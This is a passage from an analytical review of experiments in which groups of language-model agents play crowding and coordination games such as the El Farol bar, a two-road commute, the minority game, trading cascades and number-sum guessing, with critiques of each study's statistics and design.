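Mori and Johnson attribute the overcrowding mainly to similarity among the agents. In their view, the agents share habits of reasoning and read the same short history, so they find the same false patterns in it and make the same choices. For example, if the bar was empty twice in a row, they all conclude that it will be empty again.

But agents can overload a bar even if their choices are independent, because each goes too often. Three agents who each go with probability 0.8, independently of one another, will overload a one-place bar in about 90% of rounds. The previous section's formula for correlated choices describes a different problem, in which agents go at a reasonable rate but tend to pick the same nights.

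The experiments include a measure that can help to tell these apart, called effective diversity. It starts from the correlation ρ between each pair of agents' sequences of choices:

S = N² / (sum of ρ² over all ordered pairs, including each agent with itself)

For three agents, S is 3 if their choices are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The four same-persona groups scored between about 2.88 and 2.98, and the control group, which tossed coins, scored 2.80. So the agents' choices were no more correlated than coin tosses, which show some correlation by chance over a limited number of rounds.

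This is evidence against the three agents changing their choices together in response to the attendance record. Mori and Johnson warn that a high S doesn't mean useful diversity, since three optimists who nearly always go are practically interchangeable even if they stay home on different nights. The formula also treats an agent that always makes the same choice as uncorrelated with every other agent. The agents did share an inclination to go, probably because the prompt told all three to be optimists.

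If the agents are merely too eager to go, each could go with a lower probability, and independent random choices would then keep attendance near capacity. But if they react together to the same information, attendance would still swing even after its average fell. The three-agent results suggest that the agents are too eager, at least with these personas. Larger groups on a single model may behave differently, but groups of three can't show whether they do.

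### Do larger models really do worse?

The comparison of 72.5% with 53.8% is limited evidence about the effect of model size because the 43 runs also differed in the number of agents, the capacity, the personas and the type of randomness, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. If the runs with larger models happened to have more optimists, or fewer randomly flipped decisions, this could account for some or all of the difference. Mori and Johnson report no confidence intervals, standard errors or significance tests for the comparison. They write that isolating the effect of model size would require a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors.

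Their division by size also mixes generations, with GPT-4 Turbo, an April 2024 version, among the larger models and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash among the smaller ones. "More capable" is therefore a questionable label for the larger models as a group, and no model in either group is among the strongest today.

GAMA-Bench provides a partial check by comparing three sizes of Llama 3.1 under the same rules. The larger models did worse here too. Scores fell from 75.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 59.7 for the 70-billion model and 20.5 for the 405-billion model, though the last of these varied greatly between runs. But Huang and colleagues attribute the 405-billion model's score to excessive caution, whereas the larger models in the four-agent game went too often.

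The payoffs may explain the difference in direction. In GAMA-Bench, an agent that stays home always gets 5 points. The four-agent game has no safe choice, since an agent at home loses whenever the others leave room. A model with a strong preference for safety would therefore stay home in the first game, but that preference would not favor either choice in the second. This is a guess, since the two studies also differ in their models, prompts, personas and group sizes. Running one model with the same prompt under both sets of payoffs could test it.

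### Three kinds of agent

The paper's "tribes" come from a cluster analysis of 154 agents. Mori and Johnson measured how often each agent went, how often it succeeded when it did, how long it went without success, how bursty its requests were, and the share of all rounds in which it went and the bar was overloaded. They then grouped the agents using k-means, a standard method that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups, and set the number to three.

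| | Opportunistic | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 74 (48.1%) | 42 (27.3%) | 38 (24.7%) |
| Rounds in which the agent went | 84.5% | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| Efficiency | 0.131 | 0.624 | 0.101 |
| Overload contribution | 73.7% | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| Longest run without success, on average | 35.0 rounds | 10.6 rounds | 73.5 rounds |

The agent types have confusing names. The "opportunistic" agents went to the bar nearly all the time but rarely succeeded, because it was usually overloaded. The "aggressive" agents went less often and succeeded most. The "conservative" agents mostly stayed home, and three of them had no successes in 100 rounds. If each agent controlled a machine that needed a share of power, those three machines would have been off for the whole experiment, with no overload alarm to draw attention to them.

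The clusters partly reflect the personas. About three-quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic, and 58% of the risk-averse agents were conservative. Slightly more than half of the contrarians were opportunistic. Mori and Johnson suggest that a contrarian who sees a crowded bar goes the next time because it expects others to stay away. Neutral agents were most often aggressive, at 43%. The personas don't determine the outcome completely, but avoiding crowds is not very emergent behavior when the prompt tells the agent to do it.

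Mori and Johnson say their central finding about behaviour is the absence of a "steady" cluster of agents who go at roughly the capacity rate and are served regularly. But k-means with three groups always produces three groups. These were moderately separated, with a silhouette score of 0.458 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The analysis also combined runs of different lengths, so an agent in a 30-round run could never record a dry spell of more than 30 rounds.

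There is a more serious problem. According to the paper, 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model experiments with four players belonged to the aggressive cluster, with its low average overload contribution of 20.6%. It is hard to see how such agents could have overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. With two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go. The average contribution of the four must therefore be at least three-quarters of the overload rate:

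¾ × 72.5% ≈ 54%

The 20.6% is an average over all 42 aggressive agents, so the 19 large-model agents among them could have contributed more than that, but not enough more. The contributions of all 42 add up to 42 × 0.206, or about 8.7. The 20 large-model agents would need a total of at least 20 × 0.54, or about 10.9. Even if the one agent outside the cluster contributed the maximum of 1, the other 19 would need 9.9, which is more than the whole cluster's total.

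The efficiency figures are also inconsistent with the overload rate. If efficiency means the share of an agent's visits that succeed, as the paper's descriptions imply, a four-agent group with 72.5% overload can't have an overall efficiency above about 0.2, but the aggressive cluster averages 0.624.

The 20 agents might not be the ones behind the 72.5% figure, or the runs might have had very different lengths and overload rates, which would make the calculation less exact. Someone may also have mislabeled a cluster. Mori and Johnson offer their code on request, and checking the individual run logs should quickly resolve the discrepancy. Until then, it would be unwise to rely on both the 72.5% figure and the claim that nearly all these agents were of the efficient, moderate type.

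### The minority game

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a minority game among its 24 games for language models. Five players choose side A or B in each of 30 rounds, and each winner earns a point. In one version they only choose, and in another they can send messages first. A player who truthfully announces "I'll choose A" gives the others something to exploit, and a player who lies might gain, so the benchmark records misdirection and credibility as well as how often players switch sides and how well they avoid one another.

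With five players, the best possible split is three against two, so at most 40% can win each round. If everyone tosses a coin, a player wins when at most one of the other four picks the same side, which has a probability of 5/16, or about 31%. Five players who always move together never win. The gap between 31% and 40% is narrow, but a group that split three against two every round would be easy to distinguish from coin-tossers even in a single 30-round game.

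Xie and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with 50 human participants, and ran 50 games for each pairing of a model with a type of opponent. Their main results include the minority game only in an average over six group games, among them public goods, volunteering and harvesting. GPT-5.1 averaged 90.3 out of 100 for behaviour across these games, and people averaged 82.8. A model could score this high by doing well in the cooperative games while being mediocre at avoiding crowds, so the average is weak evidence of how well it plays the minority game.

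The design also doesn't show how a model performs against copies of itself, because Xie and colleagues pair each model with a range of opponents, including fixed rules such as choosing at random. A model might learn to exploit predictable opponents and still fail against its copies, since each would be trying the same strategy. An experimenter could test this by filling all five seats with one model and comparing the winning rate with 31%. With a larger group, such as 101 agents, the experimenter could also calculate the volatility and compare it with Savit and colleagues' results for simple programs at different memory lengths.

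The three-agent bar experiments are the more direct evidence on this point, because they have the payoffs of a minority game even though their prompts describe a bar. Going and staying were equally good choices in principle, yet groups with different personas overloaded the bar in 25% to 89% of rounds. An experimenter could repeat these runs with sides called A and B and personas that don't mention crowds or bars. If each side were then overcrowded in about half of the rounds, the wording of the prompts would account for most of the overcrowding at the bar. If the groups still favoured one side, a preference in the models would be the more likely cause.

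## When do copies of one model crowd onto the same option?

Groups of three or four agents are too small to show whether many copies of a model react together to the same information. The two-road game of Ezaki and colleagues is a better test because 50 copies of one model play it at once. The two roads are also identical, so if nearly all the agents pick the same one, the cause must be what they read and how they respond to it. In a bar game, agents might instead crowd in because a lively bar appeals to them.

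The cost of crowding follows from the game's travel times. If a share p of the commuters takes one road, weighting each road's time by the share of commuters who experience it gives the average trip, T:

T = p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

The average trip takes 60 minutes with an even split. A 60:40 split adds only 1.6 minutes, but an 80:20 split adds more than 14. If 50 commuters each toss a fair coin, the average trip takes 60.8 minutes, because (p − ½)² averages 1/200, where p is the share choosing one option. Copies of a model could match that without coordinating if they chose at random.

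### Four broadcasts

Ezaki and colleagues kept the rest of the prompt fixed and varied the morning broadcast. Some groups received no broadcast, some received the previous day's travel times for both roads, and some received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. The remaining groups received the tip and a warning that "many drivers are expected to see this same information and switch", so the road might become congested. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off, so the model answered without first working through the problem. Each broadcast had ten runs, and the results cover rounds 6 to 60.

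| Broadcast | Average trip | Agents who changed road each day | Agents who chose the previously emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 99% | 96% |
| Both roads' times | 71 min | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 min | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 7% | 4% |
| (Independent coin tosses) | 60.8 min | 50% | 50% |

Without a broadcast, the agents switched roads almost in unison. In one run, the random first round put 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other, and the second round reversed these numbers. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, 19 of the other 21 stayed, and the split became 2 to 48. From then on, the crowd moved to the other road every morning. The agents could not see one another's choices, but they moved together because they had all just had the same slow trip. Players in the minority game crowd together in much the same way when they learn from the same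 result.

Since 99% of agents in this condition changed road each day, the few who avoided the crowd must usually have changed too, leaving the emptier road just as the crowd arrived. This implies that about two of the 50 agents, mostly the same ones, had a fast trip day after day because they switched every morning like everyone else but had started on the other road.

Publishing both roads' travel times helped the language-model agents but slowed commuters simulated with a simple learning program. Ezaki and colleagues simulated 50 commuters who keep a running estimate of each road's travel time and choose at random, with the faster-looking road more likely. Publishing the times raised their average from 61.0 to 90.7 minutes, because they all adjusted their estimates towards the same numbers. Sharing information can therefore help or hurt, depending on how strongly the recipients already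 lean one way. The program's settings were fixed in advance and not fitted to data, so other settings might give different results.

The bare tip worked well because the agents happened to split almost evenly over whether to follow it, with 54% doing so on an average day. The share still varied more from day to day than it would have if the agents had chosen independently. The extra variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between any two agents' choices.

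In all ten runs with the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road and stayed there. Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to round 100, and the crowding continued in every run.

The average trips with no broadcast and with the warning are nearly the same, but the agents behaved in opposite ways. To see this, let f be the share of agents who choose the previously emptier road on a given day. The average trip over a run is then

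60 + 160(average f − ½)² + 160 Var(f)

The middle term is the time lost to a steady lean towards or away from that road, and the last is the time lost to day-to-day variation in f. Nearly everyone chose the emptier road when there was no broadcast, and nearly everyone avoided it after the warning, so in each case the lean adds about 34 minutes and the variation almost nothing. With the bare tip, the lean adds 0.4 minutes and the variation about 4.

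### One step of anticipation, taken by everyone

Suppose the tip names Route A. A driver who ignores the others takes A. A driver who thinks one step ahead expects the others to fill A and takes B. Taking B works well as long as most drivers don't think ahead. If all 50 think ahead, B fills up and A stays almost empty, so the warning has prevented the rush to A that it forecast. The next morning's broadcast names A again, with the same warning.

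Another step of reasoning would not help the copies, just as it does not help identical players in the El Farol bar problem. If all 50 copies concluded that A would be empty, they would all choose it.

The warned groups settled close to a split of 47 to 3. At that split, the crowded road takes

20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes

If one agent leaves it, the other road carries four agents and takes

20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes

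By changing its choice alone, the agent saves almost 69 minutes. So the crowding is not an equilibrium, and self-interest can't explain it. Some of the overcrowding at the bar was different, because the payoffs gave agents a reason to go.

The agents had enough information to notice their mistake. Their prompt gave travel times of about 20 minutes for a nearly empty road and about 100 for one that almost everyone takes. Each agent's record showed trips of around 95 minutes, so the agent could have inferred that the other road was nearly empty. Showing the previous day's times for both roads below the warning made only a modest difference. The share of agents taking the emptier road rose from 4% to 13%, and the average trip fell to 86 minutes. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues also added the road named in each past tip to the agents' records. The records then showed that the forecast had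 been wrong day after day, yet the crowding became almost total, with an average trip of 99.6 minutes.

Experience had little effect on warned agents. In groups of 20, they changed road only 3% of the time after a slow trip, while those who had a fast trip on the empty road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day. A commuter who learned from results would switch after a slow trip and stay after a fast one.

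The current message kept the agents on the crowded road. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times at round 31, at least 96% of agents in each run immediately switched to the less crowded road. This moved the jam there at first, but within a few rounds the average trip fell to about 70 minutes. When they instead replaced the travel times with the tip and warning, no agent in any of the five runs took the road that the tip named. The first change removed the warning and added travel times at the same time, so it doesn't show what removing the warning alone would do.

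It is less certain that the agents were anticipating one another. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues examined, 89% of the warned agents' one-sentence reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. But the warning had supplied those ideas, and a model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer. An agent could also avoid Route A without strategic reasoning, simply because it trusts the broadcast that A may become congested. The best evidence for anticipation comes from GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, which avoided the emptier road even when the tip came without a warning. In that condition, 88% of its reasons in the run examined mentioned the other drivers.

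Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which encourages the reasoning that causes crowding. Ezaki and colleagues did not test a version without this instruction. The prompts also stated that all the other drivers faced exactly the same choice. Superrational players would have used that fact to settle on a coin toss. The warned agents did not, though nobody had told them that the other drivers were copies of the same model.

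### Warning only some of the agents

If too many of the 50 agents favor the same option, giving some of them a different message can balance the group. In another set of runs, Ezaki and colleagues gave some agents the tip and warning and the rest plain travel times. The average trip was shortest, at 63.5 minutes, when 12 of the 50 agents received the warning. It rose to 67 minutes when 25 received it and to 87 minutes when 44 did. The pattern was the same in groups of 20, where the average trip was shortest, at 65 minutes, when five agents received the warning.

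A rough calculation explains this. About 69.5% of agents who see plain travel times choose the previously emptier road, compared with 3.8% of those who see the warning. If a share x of the group receives the warning and both kinds of agent keep their habits, the road attracts half the group when

0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x = 0.5

This gives x ≈ 0.30, close to the best share in the experiment. However, the calculation underestimates the average trip time, partly because it leaves out day-to-day variation. For 12 warned agents, it predicts 60.2 minutes.

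Selective warning resembles the mediator who tells some people to go to the bar and others to stay home, except that these agents don't know that others receive a different message. Someone must also measure how the model responds to each message and then choose the right proportion of each. The result was only slightly better than with the bare tip (64 minutes) and still worse than with coin tosses.

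### Which models lock onto one road

Ezaki and colleagues call a run "frozen" if, on average, at least 75% of agents are on the busier road, no more than 20% change road each day, and the same road stays busier for at least ten rounds in a row. They repeated the tip and the warning with other models and with reasoning switched on, using five runs for each combination:

| Model and setting | Average trip, tip | Average trip, tip and warning | Frozen runs, tip | Frozen runs, tip and warning |
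|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning, temperature 1 | 63.9 min | 91.5 min | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 min | 70.0 min | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 min | 74.7 min | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 min | 78.4 min | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92.4 min | 89.5 min | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
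| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 min | 88.0 min | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 min | 83.3 min | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The first row shows that sampling randomness alone doesn't prevent crowding. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.7, and raising it to 1 shortened the warned agents' trips by only 2.5 minutes. The model strongly preferred the crowded road, so random sampling seldom selected the other one.

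Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash never froze, but they didn't handle the roads well either. Under the bare tip, only about a quarter of their agents took the emptier road, so their trips were already long and the warning could add less travel time. The warning lowered that share to 13% in both models. It also made the agents' choices steadier from day to day, which offset much of the travel time added by avoiding the tipped road even more. Three of the Claude runs didn't count as frozen only because slightly more than 20% of agents changed road each day. The sudden jump from 64 to 95 minutes therefore occurred only in GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, but avoiding the road that the tip names is more common.

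Reasoning reduced crowding in one GPT model and increased it in the other. Warned GPT-5.4-mini agents crowded less when they reasoned, with about a quarter taking the emptier road, although trips were longer at medium effort than at low effort. Luna did fairly well on the bare tip without reasoning, but at its default reasoning setting it froze in every run, with or without the warning. This may be because reasoning leads Luna to predict the other drivers' response even without a warning, and all its copies make the same prediction.

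The wording of the warning also matters. A more forceful version produced almost total crowding among GPT-5.4-mini agents, at 99.8 minutes. One of two paraphrases gave nearly the same result as the original. The other, which said only that the road "may not stay clear", led to an average of 83 minutes and no frozen runs.

### People on the same roads

Human groups did not show this sensitivity to the warning. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online and put them in twelve groups of 20, with a small bonus for short trips. Over the analysed rounds, the six groups that saw plain travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4-mini agents took 73 minutes with plain travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. Twenty people choosing by coin toss would also average 62.0 minutes, so the human groups were not exceptionally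 well coordinated.

Some people nearly always took the previously emptier road and others nearly always avoided it, and these habits lasted. Under the warning, how often a person took that road in the first half of the game correlated at 0.81 with how often they took it in the second half. The standard deviation of these rates across people was 0.27, three times what it would be if everyone had tossed a coin, but the average was 51%, so the two habits cancelled out. Among 100 warned agents, by contrast, 98 took the previously emptier road on fewer than 10% of days.

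This variety may have kept the roads balanced, much as Arthur's agents depended on holding different predictors, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, and identical people choosing at random would also have balanced the roads. The comparison with the language-model agents is also imperfect, because the people had money at stake, had only 10 to 15 seconds for each choice, and were not asked to anticipate one another.

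In a further 24 groups, people and GPT-5.4-mini agents shared the roads, and everyone received the tip and warning. People knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many. The agents behaved as before, almost never taking the road that the tip named, and people increasingly took it:

| Group | People who took the emptier road | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
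|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

With 15 agents on one road, five people cannot balance the traffic. If all five take the other road, their trip takes 40 minutes and the agents' trip takes 80, which is close to what happened. The people made the group as a whole much faster than 20 agents alone, but they got most of the benefit. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, and none of the agents did.

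People could exploit the agents without understanding them. They tended to change road after a slow trip and stay after a fast one, which was enough to lead them to the empty road. When asked afterwards what percentage of the players were automated, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average, when the true figures were 25%, 50% and 75%.

Traffic was less evenly split across the roads with 15 agents than with five in all eight sets of groups that Ezaki and colleagues compared. Their planned test gives p = 0.004 if the eight sets are independent. But some sets shared recruitment sessions, and combining those leaves too few sets for any result to reach the 5% significance level. The unequal trips are harder to doubt, because they follow directly from the road formula once the agents cluster.

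### Traders who ignore the crowd

Experiments with simulated traders appear to show the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated an experiment from a 2009 paper by Cipriani and Guarino, but with four language models instead of 32 finance professionals. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all now well behind the newest ones.

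The traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, the past trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who would make the same trade whatever the signal is in an information cascade. Hansen and Lee call the cascade herding if the trade follows the majority of past trades, and contrarian if it goes against them. This meaning of herding is narrower than crowding onto one road, because it requires traders to set aside their own information and follow others.

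Hansen and Lee ran two main versions of the game. In the first, following the private signal is always best, and the language models did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second, prices respond slowly to trades, so copying earlier traders is sometimes profitable. The models followed their signals in 97% of those decisions and the professionals in 51%. Cascade trades made up 9% of the models' decisions in the first version and none in the second, compared with 19% and 12% for people. All of the models' cascade trades were contrarian. In the first version, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro fully followed their signals less often than people did, mainly because they often traded on one signal and did nothing on the other.

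The models herded less because they mostly ignored what other traders had done. In one case, the past trades were four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, which is correct only if the past trades carry no information. Taking those trades into account gives 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice either way. When Hansen and Lee explained to the models when herding would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version. Their independence, which lost them money, was therefore partly due to the prompt.

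Some other trading studies also found little imitation. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave some simulated traders a disposition to herd. This made Qwen agents quicker to adopt the majority's trading style but had no consistent effect on the other models tested.

### Following others and reacting alike

The trading and road results are compatible because the traders have different information. Suppose 50 copies of a model trade an asset worth 100, and each follows its own signal. On average, 35 receive a good signal and buy, while 15 receive a bad one and sell. The copies all use the same rule, but their signals are independent, so their trades differ. On the roads, all agents in a group with a single broadcast get the same message, and their personal records are also very similar. Agents that act on their own information therefore choose the same road.

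Copies could also act in unison in the trading game without following other traders. A trader who ignores past trades never values the asset above 70, so once the price passes 70, that trader sells whatever the signal. Every copy that makes the same calculation also sells. Hansen and Lee explain the contrarian trades this way. A count of herding would not detect this shared selling. They found a clearer shared error when they used red for a good signal and green for a bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, although the instructions explained the colours. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave aside the risk that many traders use the same model, which they treat as a separate source of correlated trading.

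*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) shows how strong a common reaction can be. Three recent models received market snapshots in which they held 300 shares, and half of the snapshots included a single unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the report, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them, nearly always the whole holding. None of the models was copying another trader. If many accounts had held the same shares and received the same report, they would have tried to sell together.

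Traders in the same market can make similar choices even when they seldom imitate one another. Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, found that language-model traders seldom produced the booms and crashes typical of human groups, but that their final portfolios were more alike than people's. Such markets may not reliably avoid bubbles, however. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a later study of simulated asset markets, warns that it is hard to know whether language-model traders will produce one.

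Language models sometimes take the crowd into account. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the adapted version, each agent picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. In some groups, the agents could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. Each group used only one model, and the study covered 13 models.

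Seeing the counts changed every model's recommendations. On average, the recommendations moved about nine times as far from the agents' independent judgments as people's choices did in the original experiment, or four times as far when the list put the most popular songs first. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices came closer to the songs' independent appeal, but the language-model groups showed no consistent correction. Reasoning models generally followed the counts less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result. The comparison with people is rough because they listened to and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations.

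The tasks differ in ways that could explain why models followed others here but not in the trading game. A trader's private signal has a stated accuracy, so a model can calculate a value from that signal alone. Song lyrics can't be judged by a formula like this, so a popularity count may have more influence on the answer. The music agents also lost nothing by agreeing with one another, whereas each extra commuter lengthens the trip for everyone on the same road. The warned commuters never saw a count of other drivers' choices, and most of them ended up in the crowd even though they said they were trying to avoid it.

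## Do identical agents settle into different roles?

Copies of one model could share a bar or a road well if some used it regularly and others stayed away. Total attendance alone can't show whether this happens. Accounts of individual agents are also unreliable evidence, since at least one of 20 agents will probably behave unusually.

### What would count as a role

For a group to have divided roles, three things should be true:

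- The differences between agents last. Agents that go to the bar more than others in the first half of a game also do so in the second half.
- Nobody wrote the differences into the prompts.
- The differences bring the group's total closer to what the resource can bear.

The behaviour clusters in the three- and four-agent bar experiments largely fail the second condition, because the prompts gave the agents their personalities. By contrast, people in the two-road game had lasting habits that nobody had assigned to them.

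To check the first condition, a researcher can shuffle the names attached to the choices within each round. This keeps attendance in every round the same but removes any individual habits. If the real agents' attendance rates differ much more than the shuffled ones do, the agents are not interchangeable. But this test can mislead in short games. An agent that tends to repeat its last choice may go often for 20 rounds and rarely for the next 20 without having a lasting preference. Comparing the two halves of a long record helps rule out such drift.

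The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose agent i goes to the bar with its own probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The variance of attendance A is then the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which works out as

Var(A) = N[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

where p̄ is the agents' average probability and Var(p) measures how much their probabilities differ. With 100 agents who all go with probability 0.6, attendance has a standard deviation of 4.9. If half of them go with probability 0.8 and half with 0.4, the standard deviation only falls to 4.5, although anyone comparing two such agents would notice the difference within a few months. It reaches zero when 60 agents always go and 40 never do. So mild habits hardly help the group, and strong ones help a great deal.

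### Twenty agents around a bar

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* makes the boldest claim about roles. Takata and colleagues placed 20 agents, all running a 2024 version of GPT-4o, at random points on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, every agent moved one square or stood still, sent a message to agents within five squares, and wrote a short memory that the program added to its next prompt. The prompt set no goal. For agents inside the bar, it stated whether the bar was comfortable, which meant that fewer than 12 agents were there. The agents began without memories, so at first they could differ only in their names, their positions and the randomness of sampling.

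In all ten runs, attendance rose and settled slightly above the threshold of 12. Agents inside the bar chose to stand still 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. Those that moved when it was crowded tended to move outwards.

Agents outside the bar stood still 39.0% of the time when it had room and 81.2% of the time when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for conditions to improve. But agents outside weren't told whether the bar was crowded and couldn't exchange messages with agents inside, so they could learn about crowding only from their own memories or from an agent that had just left. Timing probably explains at least part of the difference. The bar had room early in a run, when most agents outside were still walking towards it. By the time it filled up, many of those still outside had formed groups and stopped.

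Takata and colleagues report no random baseline. Agents wandering at random would spend about 4% of their time on the bar's squares, which would put fewer than one of the 20 inside on average, so these agents were clearly drawn to the bar. A more useful baseline would be 20 identical simple programs that walk to the bar, mostly stand still while it is comfortable and often leave when it isn't. Their attendance would also hover around the threshold, so attendance of about 12 is not evidence that the agents had different roles.

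The evidence for an altruistic role comes from one agent. When the bar became crowded, Agent 18 left and sent a message saying that it was moving to create more space. Takata and colleagues say that it did this consistently while most of the others pursued their own enjoyment, and that the role emerged spontaneously. Their statistical analysis of the ten runs doesn't cover this role, so it is unclear whether other runs had a similar agent or whether Agent 18 left more often than chance would predict.

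Even if agents have no distinct roles, some agent will tend to look public-spirited by chance. Suppose every agent independently has a 30% chance of leaving in each crowded spell, and each run has five such spells. The chance that at least one of 20 agents leaves all five times is only about 5%, but among the 200 agents in ten runs it is nearly 40%.

Other observations in the study are evidence against fixed roles. The agents' messages fell into three groups: invitations sent on the way to the bar, plans to wait outside, and enthusiasm inside. The same agent could send all three kinds at different times, which Takata and colleagues describe as "situational adaptation rather than fixed roles". What the agents said depended mostly on where they were, whereas their private memories stayed distinct and drifted apart.

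Drift of this kind could become a role, because an agent that writes "I make space when it is crowded" in its memory will read that sentence at the next step. A researcher could test this by swapping the memories of an altruistic agent and another agent halfway through a run. If the second agent became altruistic and the first stopped, the memory would be the source of the altruism.

A more likely sign of lasting division is that agents who stayed in the bar after it became crowded had, on average, already been there longer than those who left within 50 steps. A "last in, first out" rule would separate regulars from occasional visitors without anyone assigning the roles. But newcomers may have left more often because they were still near the edge, and attendance still remained above the threshold.

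In an additional run with a different starting arrangement, the agents gathered outside and went in together, and then several subgroups agreed to leave, which made the bar comfortable. This was only one run, and the agents reached the split by talking, so it provides little evidence about copies that can't communicate.

### Guesses that must add up

A number game gives a cleaner test because the agents can't talk and the group either hits the target or misses it. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which groups of 2 to 17 players try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. Each player picked a whole number from 0 to 50. In half of the games, the players then learned only whether their total was too high or too low, and in the other half they also learned by how much. A group had 15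 rounds to succeed and played ten games in a row. The human results came from a 2011 study by Michael Roberts and Goldstone, and the models played with the same group sizes and hidden numbers.

The players in this game don't compete, but behaving identically can still keep them from reaching the target. If the sum of ten players' guesses is 10 too high and each player lowers their guess by 10, the sum ends up 90 too low. Lowering each guess by 1 would fix the error. But if the sum is only 1 too high, no identical change works, and one player has to lower their guess while the other nine keep theirs. Ten players who always choose the same number can only reach sums that are multiples of ten.

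Some of the model groups seem to have hit this limit. With numerical feedback and no step-by-step reasoning, groups of four to seven Gemini 2.0 Flash agents solved 7 of 25 games, all in exactly two rounds. If every agent makes the same first guess and then takes an equal share of the correction, the group succeeds in round two when the hidden number divides evenly by the number of players. For these group sizes, that would happen about 21% of the time, and the actual success rate was 28%. Maini and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they observed that copies of a model sometimes made identical guesses.

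They attribute much of the models' trouble to overreaction. To measure it, they fitted a line relating the change in a group's total to its previous error. A slope of −1 means the group corrects the whole error on average. Human groups averaged −0.77, which leaves about 23% of the error uncorrected, and model groups averaged −1.39, which overshoots by 39% of the error.

An overshoot of 39% wouldn't by itself stop a group from converging, because the error still shrinks each round. Some groups overshot by much more than that average. Medium-sized groups of Gemini agents with step-by-step reasoning had a slope of −1.92, so an error of 50 would become one of 46 in the other direction. Smaller corrections didn't guarantee success either. Large groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents without step-by-step reasoning had a slope of −0.52 and still solved only one of their 20 numerical games.

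People also changed their guesses less often as they approached the target. In numerical games, 4% of people in small groups kept one guess for the whole game, rising to 12% in medium groups and 19% in groups of 10 to 17. No model agent did this. In a group of 17, 19% is about three people, which leaves 14 others to coordinate. Some of the three may have stopped paying attention, but their fixed guesses still make the others' task easier. In some of the larger groups, individual players also kept their guesses fixed in game after game, so the human groups come closer to lasting roles than the model groups do.

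But groups can succeed without such roles. When DeepSeek-V3 agents reasoned step by step and learned only whether they were too high or too low, groups of four to seven solved all 25 of their games, while human groups solved 12 of theirs. Random variation in the agents' guesses may have been enough to reach the target. Human groups had a clearer advantage in learning, since they generally got faster over successive games and most model groups did not. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

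Maini and colleagues also tried asking for roles directly. They told agents in groups of two and three to develop a consistent way of reacting to feedback that differed from the others', and to react less if the group seemed to be overreacting. They gave these agents the group's total as well. The average number of rounds rose in five of the six comparisons. Roles matter less in such small groups, though, so the prompt might have helped more in groups of 17.

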